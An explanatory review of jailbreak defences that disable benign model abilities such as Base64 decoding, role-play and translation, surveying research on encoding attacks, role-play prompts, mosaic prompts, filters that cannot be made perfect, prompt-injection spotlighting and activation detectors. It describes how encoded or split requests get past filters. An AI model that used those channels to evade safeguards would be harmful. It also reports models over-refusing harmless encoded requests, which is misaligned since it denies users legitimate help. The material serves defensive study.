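# Disabling benign abilities to stop jailbreaks of language models, and what it costs

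## What disabling a benign ability means, and why attackers use such abilities

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue and answer text. Developers train these models to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons, and many also put separate filters around them. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to withhold. Many jailbreaks send the request through a general skill that people mostly use for harmless purposes, such as decoding, spelling out words, translating or playing a character. One defence is to remove that skill or have the model refuse every request that needs it. This closes one route for attackers, but it also stops everyone else from using the skill.

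This kind of skill is called a *benign ability*. It becomes a *channel* when someone uses it to pass along a harmful request or answer.

One example of a benign ability is reading Base64, a way of writing any data with 64 common characters, which email programs use to carry attachments. The string TyBGb3J0dW5h is Base64 for "O Fortuna", the opening of a medieval Latin poem. To decode it, a program looks up each character in a fixed table, where T, y, B and G have the numbers 19, 50, 1 and 6. It writes each number as six binary digits, joins the 24 digits and cuts them into three groups of eight. Those groups are the numbers 79, 32 and 70, which in the standard code for text stand for a capital O, a space and a capital F. The other eight characters work the same way. Decoding requires no secret key, and large models learn to do it without being deliberately taught. If the string had encoded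 a request for something the developer wanted withheld, a model could have decoded that request in the same way.

### Mismatched generalisation

The usual explanation of why such channels work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023). Developers pretrain a model on a very large and varied collection of text, then train it for safety on a much smaller and narrower one. The model learns to read Base64, Morse code and many languages during pretraining, but safety training probably contains little text like this. As a result, the model understands some inputs that it has never learned to refuse, a problem the paper calls *mismatched generalisation*.

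The researchers used 32 harmful prompts drawn from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models. When they gave the prompts unencoded, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. With the most successful of the simple Base64 attacks, those rates rose to 34% and 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, stayed at 3%. It could not read Base64, which made 91% of its responses unclear but protected it, at least against this kind of attack. These rates are for models from early 2023 and are a poor guide to today's. The evidence for the explanation was also indirect, because the researchers could not inspect the training data. But the explanation is still in use, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it and tests it with combinations of attacks that a model resists individually.

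Encodings such as Base64 appeal to attackers because free tools produce them instantly and the encoded text looks nothing like an ordinary request. Rare languages are similarly useful, because a model may have learned a language from the web while seeing few or no safety examples in it. Developers had claimed that safety training carries over from one language to another, but Wei and colleagues saw the success of Base64 attacks as a reason for caution about how far it does.

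Role-play fits this explanation less well. Wei and colleagues attribute the best-known role-play attacks to *competing objectives*. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and elaborate instructions to stay in character make these aims conflict. Their results support this. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of the harmful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, so the weaker model was more vulnerable to this prompt. A fictional frame may also make a request unlike the examples used in safety training, so the two explanations can overlap, but role-play attacks probably won't behave like cipher attacks.

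Disabling a benign ability is an alternative to training the model against each attack as it appears. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes such patching as a cat-and-mouse game, with Base64 and foreign languages among its examples. The paper compares it to fixing memory errors in C and C++, which persist after decades of repairs. The lasting solution has been to use languages that rule these errors out, such as Go, whose designers left out arithmetic on memory addresses. Disabling a benign ability seems similar, in that everyone gives up something useful to eliminate a whole class of attacks. The analogy is limited, however, because the designers of a programming language can list what it permits, while nobody has such a list for a language model.

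### Five ways to disable an ability

The table lists the methods from deepest to shallowest, starting with changes to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and ending with changes only to the product around the model.

| Method | What the user sees | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the ability from the weights | Wrong or garbled answers, since the skill is gone | The developer, by retraining or restoring a saved copy; anyone who holds the weights, by further training |
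| Training blanket refusal | A refusal, whatever the request asks for | The developer, by further training; an attacker, by finding a way past the refusal |
| Filtering the format | A blocked request or an error message | The operator, by changing a setting |
| Rewriting inputs so that the format breaks | An answer to a slightly different request, often with no notice of the change | The operator, by dropping the step |
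| Withdrawing a product or API feature | A missing option, or a closed account | The company, by restoring it |

Removing an ability from the weights is the least familiar of these methods. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on simple stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish, and let the examples labelled as Spanish change only those parts. After training, they set those parts to zero. The model lost its Spanish but kept its English, though its English was somewhat worse than that of a model trained without the labelled Spanish.

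They then removed biology from a larger model trained on the English Wikipedia, which slowed its learning of everything else by 6%. Restoring the knowledge to the level of an untreated model took further training on about 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text, compared with 13 million after an older technique that suppresses knowledge once training is finished. Both models were tiny by commercial standards, and Spanish is unusually easy to label because software can tell it from English. Labels for other subjects are less accurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it marked were relevant, and following it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Labels for "playing a character" would probably be no more accurate.

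*Blanket refusal* leaves the skill in place and teaches the model to decline every request that uses it. Claude v1.3 came close to this with role-play. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play frame, which is an example of *over-refusal*. A single control prompt is weak evidence of how often the model over-refused. Measuring that properly requires the *harm gap*, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones.

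A format filter usually relies on a *classifier*, which flags requests or answers as harmful and can be a separate model or a detector inside the main one. Prompt Shields, a filter that Microsoft offers to businesses building on its AI platform, lists "Role-Play" and "Encoding Attacks" among its categories. Microsoft's definition of an encoding attack requires an attempt to get round the system's rules, but one of its examples is a user who asks to talk only in URL encoding (the notation that web addresses use for spaces and symbols) and makes no harmful request. A harmless request that a classifier flags is a *false positive*. Microsoft advises customers who see too many of these to switch from blocking to "annotate", which logs the request and lets it through. Operators can also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a *safety margin*, or use a *fallback*, which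 sends flagged requests to a less capable model.

Filters also differ in how they treat anything not on their list. A *blocklist* permits it, while an *allowlist* refuses it. An allowlist therefore blocks channels that nobody has thought of, but also harmless uses that nobody has thought of.

Rewriting the input requires no judgement about the request. A program alters every input in a way that leaves ordinary prose readable but breaks fragile formats such as Base64. A crude version puts all text into lower case. The Base64 string for "O Fortuna", TyBGb3J0dW5h, then becomes tybgb3j0dw5h, which no longer decodes to readable text. In more elaborate versions, a second model paraphrases the request first.

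Withdrawal is the bluntest method, and companies use it for reasons other than jailbreaks. In October 2025 Character.AI, a platform where people create characters and chat with them, announced plans to bar users under 18. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes growing alarm among parents and regulators about what such platforms expose children to as the background to the decision.

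### What people use these abilities for

Programmers decode Base64 to read the contents of emails, web pages and configuration files. People ask for words letter by letter when they dictate a surname, learn a language or get stuck on a crossword. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. One edition (OpenAI, 2025) instructs them to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format text that the user supplies, even where the result would otherwise count as restricted. Under that edition, it is a violation to refuse to translate into German a traveller's question about whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it, or to refuse to turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet because it contains phone numbers.

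OpenAI reasoned that a user who already has a text gains little dangerous help from seeing it in another form, and that many simpler tools can translate or encode it anyway. It also noted that some legitimate work, such as content moderation, requires handling unpleasant material. A model may transform what the user pasted in, but may not add new content by filling in missing steps or correcting dangerous instructions. Blanket refusal ignores this distinction between the ability to transform text and its use as a channel for new dangerous content. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the document had been reorganised, so the 2025 wording is best read as a record of the argument.

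Role-play is a very popular pastime. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million character descriptions from Character.AI in 2025, analysed 2,468 of them closely, and read 2,078 Reddit posts by users. They found two prominent uses, romantic or intimate role-play with plots like those of romance novels, and collaborative storytelling in invented settings. The 1,468 most popular characters had a median of nearly 29 million message exchanges. The descriptions show what their writers wanted from a character, which may differ from what the chats delivered, and some users complained of too much sexual content and others of too little.

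Role-play that is not a jailbreak can therefore still carry other risks. But the role-play category in Microsoft's security filter covers requests that give the system a persona without its existing limits, and also requests that assign it "emotions, thoughts, and opinions". Read literally, the second part covers almost every character on the platform.

### Defences that need the same abilities

Some defences stop working if the model cannot decode text. The clearest example is a defence against *indirect prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the model obeys them while working for an innocent user. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) proposes marking the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from real instructions, and tests three kinds of mark.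 The first puts special symbols at the beginning and end of the document, the second puts a symbol between all the words, and the third converts the whole document to Base64 or another code and tells the model to decode it but not to obey any instructions in it.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When summarising unmarked documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the instruction roughly half the time or more. Putting symbols at the two ends of the document cut that rate by about half, and putting them between the words cut it to about 3%. Encoding the document cut it to zero, or to 1.8% when the task was answering questions. The keyword attack is simple, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods would work against an attacker who adapts to them. A more important result is that GPT-4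 did most standard language tasks as well on encoded text as on plain text, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse because it made decoding mistakes. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. A developer who had removed the ability to read Base64 from a model's weights could not use this defence, and a model trained to refuse all Base64 would presumably refuse the protected document.

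Microsoft now offers Base64 spotlighting as an option in Prompt Shields, which also classifies encoding as a type of attack. The option is off by default. It makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push large files over the size limit. Models occasionally mention the encoding to users who didn't ask about it.

Some forms of spotlighting rely less on decoding. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test that inserted a marker at every eighth character of emails. The marker worked mainly by splitting trigger phrases into pieces the model was less likely to recognise, which is closer to rewriting the input than to labelling it. The model's summaries of the emails mostly kept their quality.

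Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that the safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it guards. On that view, the defender should want more decoding ability, at least in the filter.

### Counting the cost

A fair evaluation of any of these defences has to cover how many harmful requests it stops, how many harmless requests it refuses, and how much worse it makes the remaining answers. The loss of quality is easy to miss because rewriting, or removing an ability from the weights, may make many answers slightly worse without causing any refusals.

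How blanket refusal compares with a classifier depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 decoding requests is harmful. Blanket refusal then turns away 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. A classifier that catches nine in ten harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless ones would, over 100,000 requests, stop nine of the ten harmful ones and refuse about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 111 for each harmful one stopped. That is far better than blanket refusal, but more than 99% of the requests the classifier refuses are still harmless.

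Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents and on which harmless requests are refused. If each refusal wastes a minute, 9,999 of them waste about 167 hours. That is little time to lose for withholding real help with a biological weapon, but far too much for withholding advice on cutting down a stop sign. Refusing harmless requests also affects some users more than others. Someone who wants a string decoded can paste it into a free website, but someone halfway through a story with an invented character has no such obvious alternative.

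The count of harmful requests stopped is the least reliable of the three, because an attacker who is refused can try another method. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, so that ability was in effect already disabled. Yet for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one of their other attacks on the model succeeded.

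## What theory says about closing one channel at a time

Closing channels one at a time works only if the attacker eventually runs out of them, and counting suggests that this won't happen. Letter substitutions, which are only one family of codes, replace each letter of the alphabet according to a fixed table. A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on, which gives 26 × 25 × ... × 1, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible tables. A program that added a billion tables to a blocklist every second would need about 13 billion years to finish.

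The number is less alarming than it looks, because a filter that can solve one letter substitution can solve most of them without a list. The pattern of common and rare letters reveals the substitution table, which is why newspapers can print these codes as puzzles. A filter could also refuse any text it cannot read. It is harder to say whether general defences like these can succeed where a list of banned codes cannot.

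### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes an influential argument that no filter can do this perfectly. It uses "censorship" for any mechanism that checks text entering or leaving a model and replaces it, perhaps with a refusal, if it is not permitted. Syntactic censorship looks only at the characters, for example by searching for words on a list. Semantic censorship judges what the text means, such as whether it explains how to commit tax fraud. Most classifiers that guard language models attempt semantic censorship.

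Their first result concerns programs written by a model, which a provider may want to withhold if they are malicious. It rests on Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A perfect detector of malicious programs, for example, could be used to find out whether any given harmless calculation ever ends. Someone could attach malicious code that runs only after the calculation ends, and the detector would flag the combined program exactly when the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

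Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to answers of limited length. For a finite set of answers, a table giving the correct verdict on each one exists in principle, even if nobody could compile it.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce text of any length, and no algorithm can decide which texts break the rules, then every filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Some over-refusal is therefore unavoidable for such a filter. But the result does not depend on how often each text occurs, so the wrongly blocked texts could all be ones that nobody would ever request. Amer and colleagues state that their result sets no minimum on the average error rate. They recommend that rules for models specify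 the tolerable error rate for a given use and kind of attacker, instead of promising that a model will never produce something.

### A proof for texts of limited length

The second result in *LLM Censorship* avoids the problem of infinite length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the answer, and that the filter does not know which code they are using. It also relies on a principle that Glukhov and colleagues call invariance, under which an encoded copy of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. This is reasonable, since putting dangerous instructions in Base64 does not make them safer when the recipient can decode them.

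Suppose a model can give only two answers, a poem and a forbidden text, and the user has told it to swap them. When the model outputs the poem, a filter that checks only the output cannot distinguish a real poem from the forbidden text in disguise. A filter that must stop every disguised forbidden text therefore has to block the poem too. The general proof pairs a group of permitted texts with an equally large group of forbidden ones. Each possible pairing is a possible code, and any permitted text could be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter must permit everything or block everything.

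The weak point is the step from saying that a text could be coded instructions to saying that it is. It is hard to set up a code that turns a particular set of instructions into a particular poem without already having the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know in advance what the model will produce, and so would need a general-purpose code. Most such codes turn prose into gibberish, which a filter can refuse without understanding it. Refusing all gibberish is a blanket refusal and has significant drawbacks, but it blocks far less than refusing every output would.

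The proof also applies only to filters that see just the answer. A filter that also reads the request might notice the instruction to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result would not hold for such a filter. In *Position*, the later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that attackers may not be able to reliably find the hard cases behind Rice's theorem, but they think attackers could reliably exploit codes and requests split into parts.

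### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

An attacker can split a request without encoding it, by asking for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and combining the answers afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call this a *mosaic prompt*. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Ordinary software also encrypts files, so a filter that checks only that part of the request would probably not block it. Disabling decoding, translation or role-play would not stop this attack.

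In the extreme case, even a model with only two permitted answers could in principle leak a forbidden text, one binary digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to compose exactly the same page each time. This is a valid objection to a claim of perfect security, but it is hardly a practical threat.

More realistic mosaics are also limited, because the attacker must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model can safely give out the letters of the alphabet, because anyone who knows how to arrange them into a forbidden text already has the text. Splitting a request therefore helps experts more than beginners.

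*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test of an obvious response, which is to monitor whole conversations. The monitor keeps a running score of how harmful a conversation looks and raises an alarm when the score climbs. It missed 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks (88%) and flagged more than one in seven clean conversations. In persona and role-play attacks, each message can be polite and harmless by itself, so the score may not rise much. Other monitors may do better, but one that follows a single conversation cannot connect parts requested from different accounts.

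### Permitting only approved texts

Glukhov and colleagues propose an allowlist for when a provider needs a guarantee. The provider writes a limited set of *prompt templates*, with slots for details, and the system passes on nothing else. An email assistant might have one template for scheduling a meeting, with slots for the people, date and time, and another for summarising a message from a named sender. A classifier picks the template closest to what the user wrote.

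An encoded text has almost no chance of matching an approved template, even if the code is new. The provider can also check every template in advance, though it must separately check whatever fills the slots. Allowing only these templates removes most of what makes a language model useful. Glukhov and colleagues note that if the provider also fixes the answer to each template, a lookup table could replace the model. Restricting a model to one kind of task is a looser and more practical form of allowlist.

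### Hiding a request in ordinary prose

Refusing gibberish stops encoded requests only if they look like gibberish, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that they need not. Their main result assumes that the filter does much less computing than the model, has no access to the model's weights, and lets through nearly all of a large and varied supply of innocent prompts. It also assumes that there are *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers the solver has.

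The best-known puzzle of this kind uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeats this with each result until they have done ten squarings. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can instead divide 2¹⁰ by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. If the puzzle uses a number hundreds of digits long in place of 77, nobody else knows a practical way to find the two factors, so a solver has to do the squarings one after another.

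In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the key is the solution to the puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a normal-looking prompt. The attacker's program writes this prompt with a language model, which chooses words partly at random, and uses their digits in place of the random numbers. A model given the method used to write the prompt can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but a filter with much less computing time cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

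Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no such filter can protect. They designed the model in their proof to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot would simply answer the innocent-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, as in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise perfect filters, but it doesn't suggest that every model has this weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by extending the result to any filter-based system and any future technology.

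The researchers also prove that, for some models, filters that rewrite prompts fail if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) could survive the same edits. Converting a prompt to lower case, for instance, destroys Base64 but would not remove a message hidden in the choice of words.

Their result for filters on answers applies even when the filter does more computing than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example of such harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. So the theorem has little bearing on weapon instructions in plain English.

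*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a small filter model from Meta, let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% when they were encoded in various simple ways. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% when encoded. A prompt that passed the filter did not necessarily succeed as an attack. The codes were also very different from the undetectable ones in the proof, and a filter that refused all encoded text could have stopped them. The experiments mainly support Wei and colleagues' earlier argument that a filter needs to be able to read whatever the model can read.

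### Reading the model instead of the text

All these proofs concern filters that examine text from outside the model. A detector can instead read the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates at each layer while processing a text. To act on a disguised request, a model has to work out what is being requested, which should leave some trace in the activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external guards as lacking this information. Reading activations also weakens the assumption that the filter does less computing than the model, because the detector uses calculations the model has already made.

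*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tests this on a privacy problem. A model with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent, who is allowed to learn about the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history. The detector computes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the agent's message, using weights learned from examples, and flags the message as an attempt to get forbidden information if the sum is above a threshold. In a test with single messages, it caught every attack and flagged no harmless messages. Llama Guard 4 also caught every attack, but flagged 76% of the harmless messages.

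Das and Fioretto then told the model to shift every letter of its answers three places along the alphabet, following an example from Glukhov and colleagues. The shifted text would be gibberish to a filter that read only the answers. The detector still separated harmful from harmless messages with high accuracy at all but the earliest layers, although by a slightly smaller margin.

This gets around the proof about answers, but the test was easy. The requests were in plain text, so the detector did not have to recognise encoded requests, and a good filter on requests might have caught them too. The test also covered only one model, one privacy task and one code. When the request is encoded, the model may not have decoded it by the end of the message, so the detector would probably have to keep running while the model writes its answer.

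The detector also has to be trained on the specific harm it is meant to catch. When Das and Fioretto trained one on general jailbreaks and tested it on the insurance task, its accuracy never exceeded 65% and was close to chance at many layers. Even two privacy tasks, insurance and scheduling, produced almost unrelated patterns in the activations. The defender therefore still needs a list, but of harms instead of codes. A list of harms is better to rely on because the defender decides what goes on it, whereas attackers can keep inventing codes.

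Das and Fioretto also tested NeuroFilter on requests split across one conversation, using 450 harmful and 450 harmless conversations for training and testing. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. If the errors were spread evenly, 90% accuracy would still mean flagging one harmless conversation in ten. Detectors trained on one version of a model were also less accurate on a further-trained version. Glukhov and colleagues left methods that use activations out of their analysis because activations are at best a proxy for what a text means, and attackers may be able to exploit the errors. NeuroFilter's results are encouraging, but they don't provide the guarantee that Glukhov and colleagues wanted.

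### Patching holes and designing for safety

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem. Williams-King and colleagues use the history of computer security to explain why patching known holes is different from designing a safe system. An attacker may need only one hole that the defender has missed. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate that professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 6,000 to 20,000 bugs in a 400,000-line program. NASA spends about $30 million a year to get one program of that size down to about four bugs, or 0.01 per 1,000 lines.

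NASA's engineers can write down what their software must do and check the code against it. Nobody has an equally precise description of a harmless answer, and Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions are hard to formalise. They also argue that developers add safety training too late, after the model is built. On this view, refusing Base64 is a patch, and removing all ability to decode would be closer to a change of design. But removing it would make the model much less useful, and someone might still teach the model a new code.

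Patches can still be worth having, because closing the easiest channel may stop someone who would paste a request into a free encoder but would not bother with anything harder. But Williams-King and colleagues expect attackers to keep winning, because a new jailbreak takes much less effort than a new defence. The proof by Ball and colleagues supports this for the model they designed, since the attacker's program needs only about as much computing time as one that writes innocent prompts. The proofs by Glukhov and colleagues do not account for the attacker's effort, and their proof about codes assumes a model that applies them without mistakes. They noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes, though a model that can run programs could let a program do the encoding.

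Security by design is more promising when the danger comes from a model's actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop any of them. An assistant without permission to send email cannot send any, however the instruction is encoded. But when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, the monitor has no later action to stop.

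## Encoded text: experiments that also count refused harmless requests

Researchers usually test how a model handles encoded text by encoding harmful requests and counting the refusals. A model that refuses everything in the code gets a perfect score on this test, even if it decodes none of the requests. To distinguish it from a model that decodes the requests and refuses them because they are harmful, researchers also need to test harmless requests encoded in the same way. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026.

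Their 200 requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme. The harmful request about defamation, for example, is paired with a harmless question about defamation. Because the themes match, a model cannot do well just by refusing sensitive subjects. The researchers tested four open models, whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from a Llama base model. All four have seven or eight billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

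Each model received every request in three forms. The first was the plain request, and the second put it in a short template that falsely labeled the text as encoded. The third used the same template but replaced 21 Latin characters with Cyrillic lookalikes, known as homoglyphs. A person would hardly notice the change, but a computer stores the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as different characters, so the model receives an unfamiliar string.

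### Computing the harm gap

When the requests were in plain text, Llama refused 92 of the 100 harmful ones and 10 of the 100 harmless ones. Its harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, was 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. The gap is 1 if a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused (of 100) | Plain: harmless refused (of 100) | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused (of 100) | Encoded: harmless refused (of 100) | Encoded: harm gap |
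|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 0.81 | 91 | 30 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 0.79 | 93 | 48 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 0.37 | 91 | 63 | 0.28 |

With encoded text, Llama refused 99 of every 100 requests, harmful and harmless alike, so its gap fell to 0. This had the same effect as a blanket refusal of the format, although nobody had told Llama to refuse it. Qwen refused nearly as many harmful requests but only 30 harmless ones, so its gap was 0.61. Llama would score slightly higher on a test with only harmful requests, and a developer who relied on that test would choose the model that refused 69 more harmless requests in every hundred.

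Such a test would be even more misleading about Mistral. The model refused 38 harmful requests in plain text and 91 when they were encoded, so encoding would appear to make it much safer. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1 to 63, and its harm gap did not improve.

The models' scores on harmful encoded requests are also too close together to be much use for ranking them. Zhang and colleagues estimated by simulation that four identical models would typically differ by about 4 refusals in 100 on these requests by chance. The real models differed by 8. On the harmless encoded requests, the real models differed by 69 refusals in 100, while identical models would differ by about 8.

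To check whether the models refused the harmless requests because they could not read them, the researchers asked each model to decode and restate the requests. The models did this successfully for 88% to 98% of the harmful requests, and three of the four did about equally well on the harmless ones. The fourth, Tülu 3, restated 88% of the harmful requests but 78% of the harmless ones, a difference too small to account for its gap.

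However, the judge, another language model, also counted answers as refusals when they only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two models from other families relabelled a sample of 200 answers, and by their estimates such answers made up about half or more of the judge's refusals. Llama only repeated the text in 37 of its 200 answers to homoglyph requests. Leaving out the repeated text hardly changed the harm gaps for homoglyphs, so the comparison between models still holds. But some of Llama's 99 "refusals" were probably failures to understand the request rather than caution. Users get no help in either case, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

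### The effect of announcing a code

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared all three forms of each request. The table shows how many harmless requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain | Template with plain text | Template with encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 12 | 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 | 46 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 12 | 64 |

Llama refused 83 harmless requests written in ordinary English because the template put a sentence mentioning a code in front of them. The template alone reduced Llama's harm gap from 0.83 to 0.16, with no characters changed. It also caused most of Tülu 3's loss but had almost no effect on Qwen, whose loss of 0.25 came from the changed characters. If the researchers had compared only plain and encoded requests, they would have attributed all of these losses to the encoding.

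When the text was plain, the announcement that it was encoded was false, and some of Llama's refusals may have been a reaction to that mismatch. But people with an innocent reason to have something decoded will normally mention that it is in code. A model that refuses because of the announcement therefore turns away people who explain what they want, while attackers can word their requests differently.

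Other researchers have found the same weakness with different kinds of prompts. The training set *WildJailbreak* includes harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, with role-play openings or instructions to adopt a persona. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion parameters refused them 17.5% of the time.

Training can reduce this kind of error. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity and triggers a refusal when it finds signs of harm. At first it fired on 78% of harmless requests inside a jailbreak wrapper. After the researchers added harmless examples of this type to its training data, it fired on none. The change is simple, but the developer has to think of the wrapper and collect examples of it. Blocklists have the same problem, though here the developer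 is listing formats the model should tolerate.

### Three stages of training

Comparing four unrelated models cannot show what causes the differences between them, because their developers used different data and methods. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner test because its developers released the model after each of three training stages. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one to the other. In the third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earns rewards for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

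| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused (of 100) | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain: harmless refused (of 100) | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused (of 100) | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Encoded: harmless refused (of 100) | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Encoded: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Plain gap minus encoded gap | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

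The encoded gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The 95% confidence interval for this increase is 0.14 to 0.38, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The whole increase came from the model answering more harmless requests. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99 to 94, which by itself would have narrowed the gap. A test limited to harmful requests would have shown no clear change or a slightly less safe model.

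However, the plain gap rose by almost exactly as much, so the difference between the two was 0.35 after the first stage and 0.34 after the last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training did not repair the problem. That fairly describes the difference, but it understates the training's effect a little. The encoded gap grew from 36% of the plain gap to 58%, and the model now refused harmless encoded requests about half the time instead of four times in five. That was still three times its refusal rate for harmless requests in plain text.

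Tülu 3's developers included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in its training to reduce over-refusal. These requests may not also explain the improvement on encoded text, because most of the gain on plain requests came in the second stage and most of the gain on encoded ones came in the third.

Zhang and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that training was gradually undoing the effect of the encoding. They had based it on refusals of harmless encoded requests, which fell at each stage, without comparing them with refusals of plain harmless requests. They then found that those had fallen too.

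### A second code, and Base64

The main comparison between models uses only homoglyphs. Zhang and colleagues tried six other encodings, but only one, mathematical bold, gave usable results on more than one model. Mathematical bold is a set of letters that Unicode, the standard for computer text, provides for formulas. People also use these letters to imitate bold type on social networks that don't offer it.

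Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests in mathematical bold, a gap of 0.18 in refusal rate. It therefore failed completely to separate the two kinds only with homoglyphs, although 0.18 is still poor. Qwen did nearly as well as in plain text, refusing 86 harmful requests and 9 harmless ones. Mistral could not read the letters at all and refused all 200 requests under the judge's broad definition of refusal.

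Tülu 3 refused only 6 harmless requests in mathematical bold, but also only 44 harmful ones. With homoglyphs, its problem had been refusing too many harmless requests. Making the model more cautious about unusual text in general would help it refuse harmful requests in mathematical bold, but it would also make it refuse even more harmless requests written with homoglyphs.

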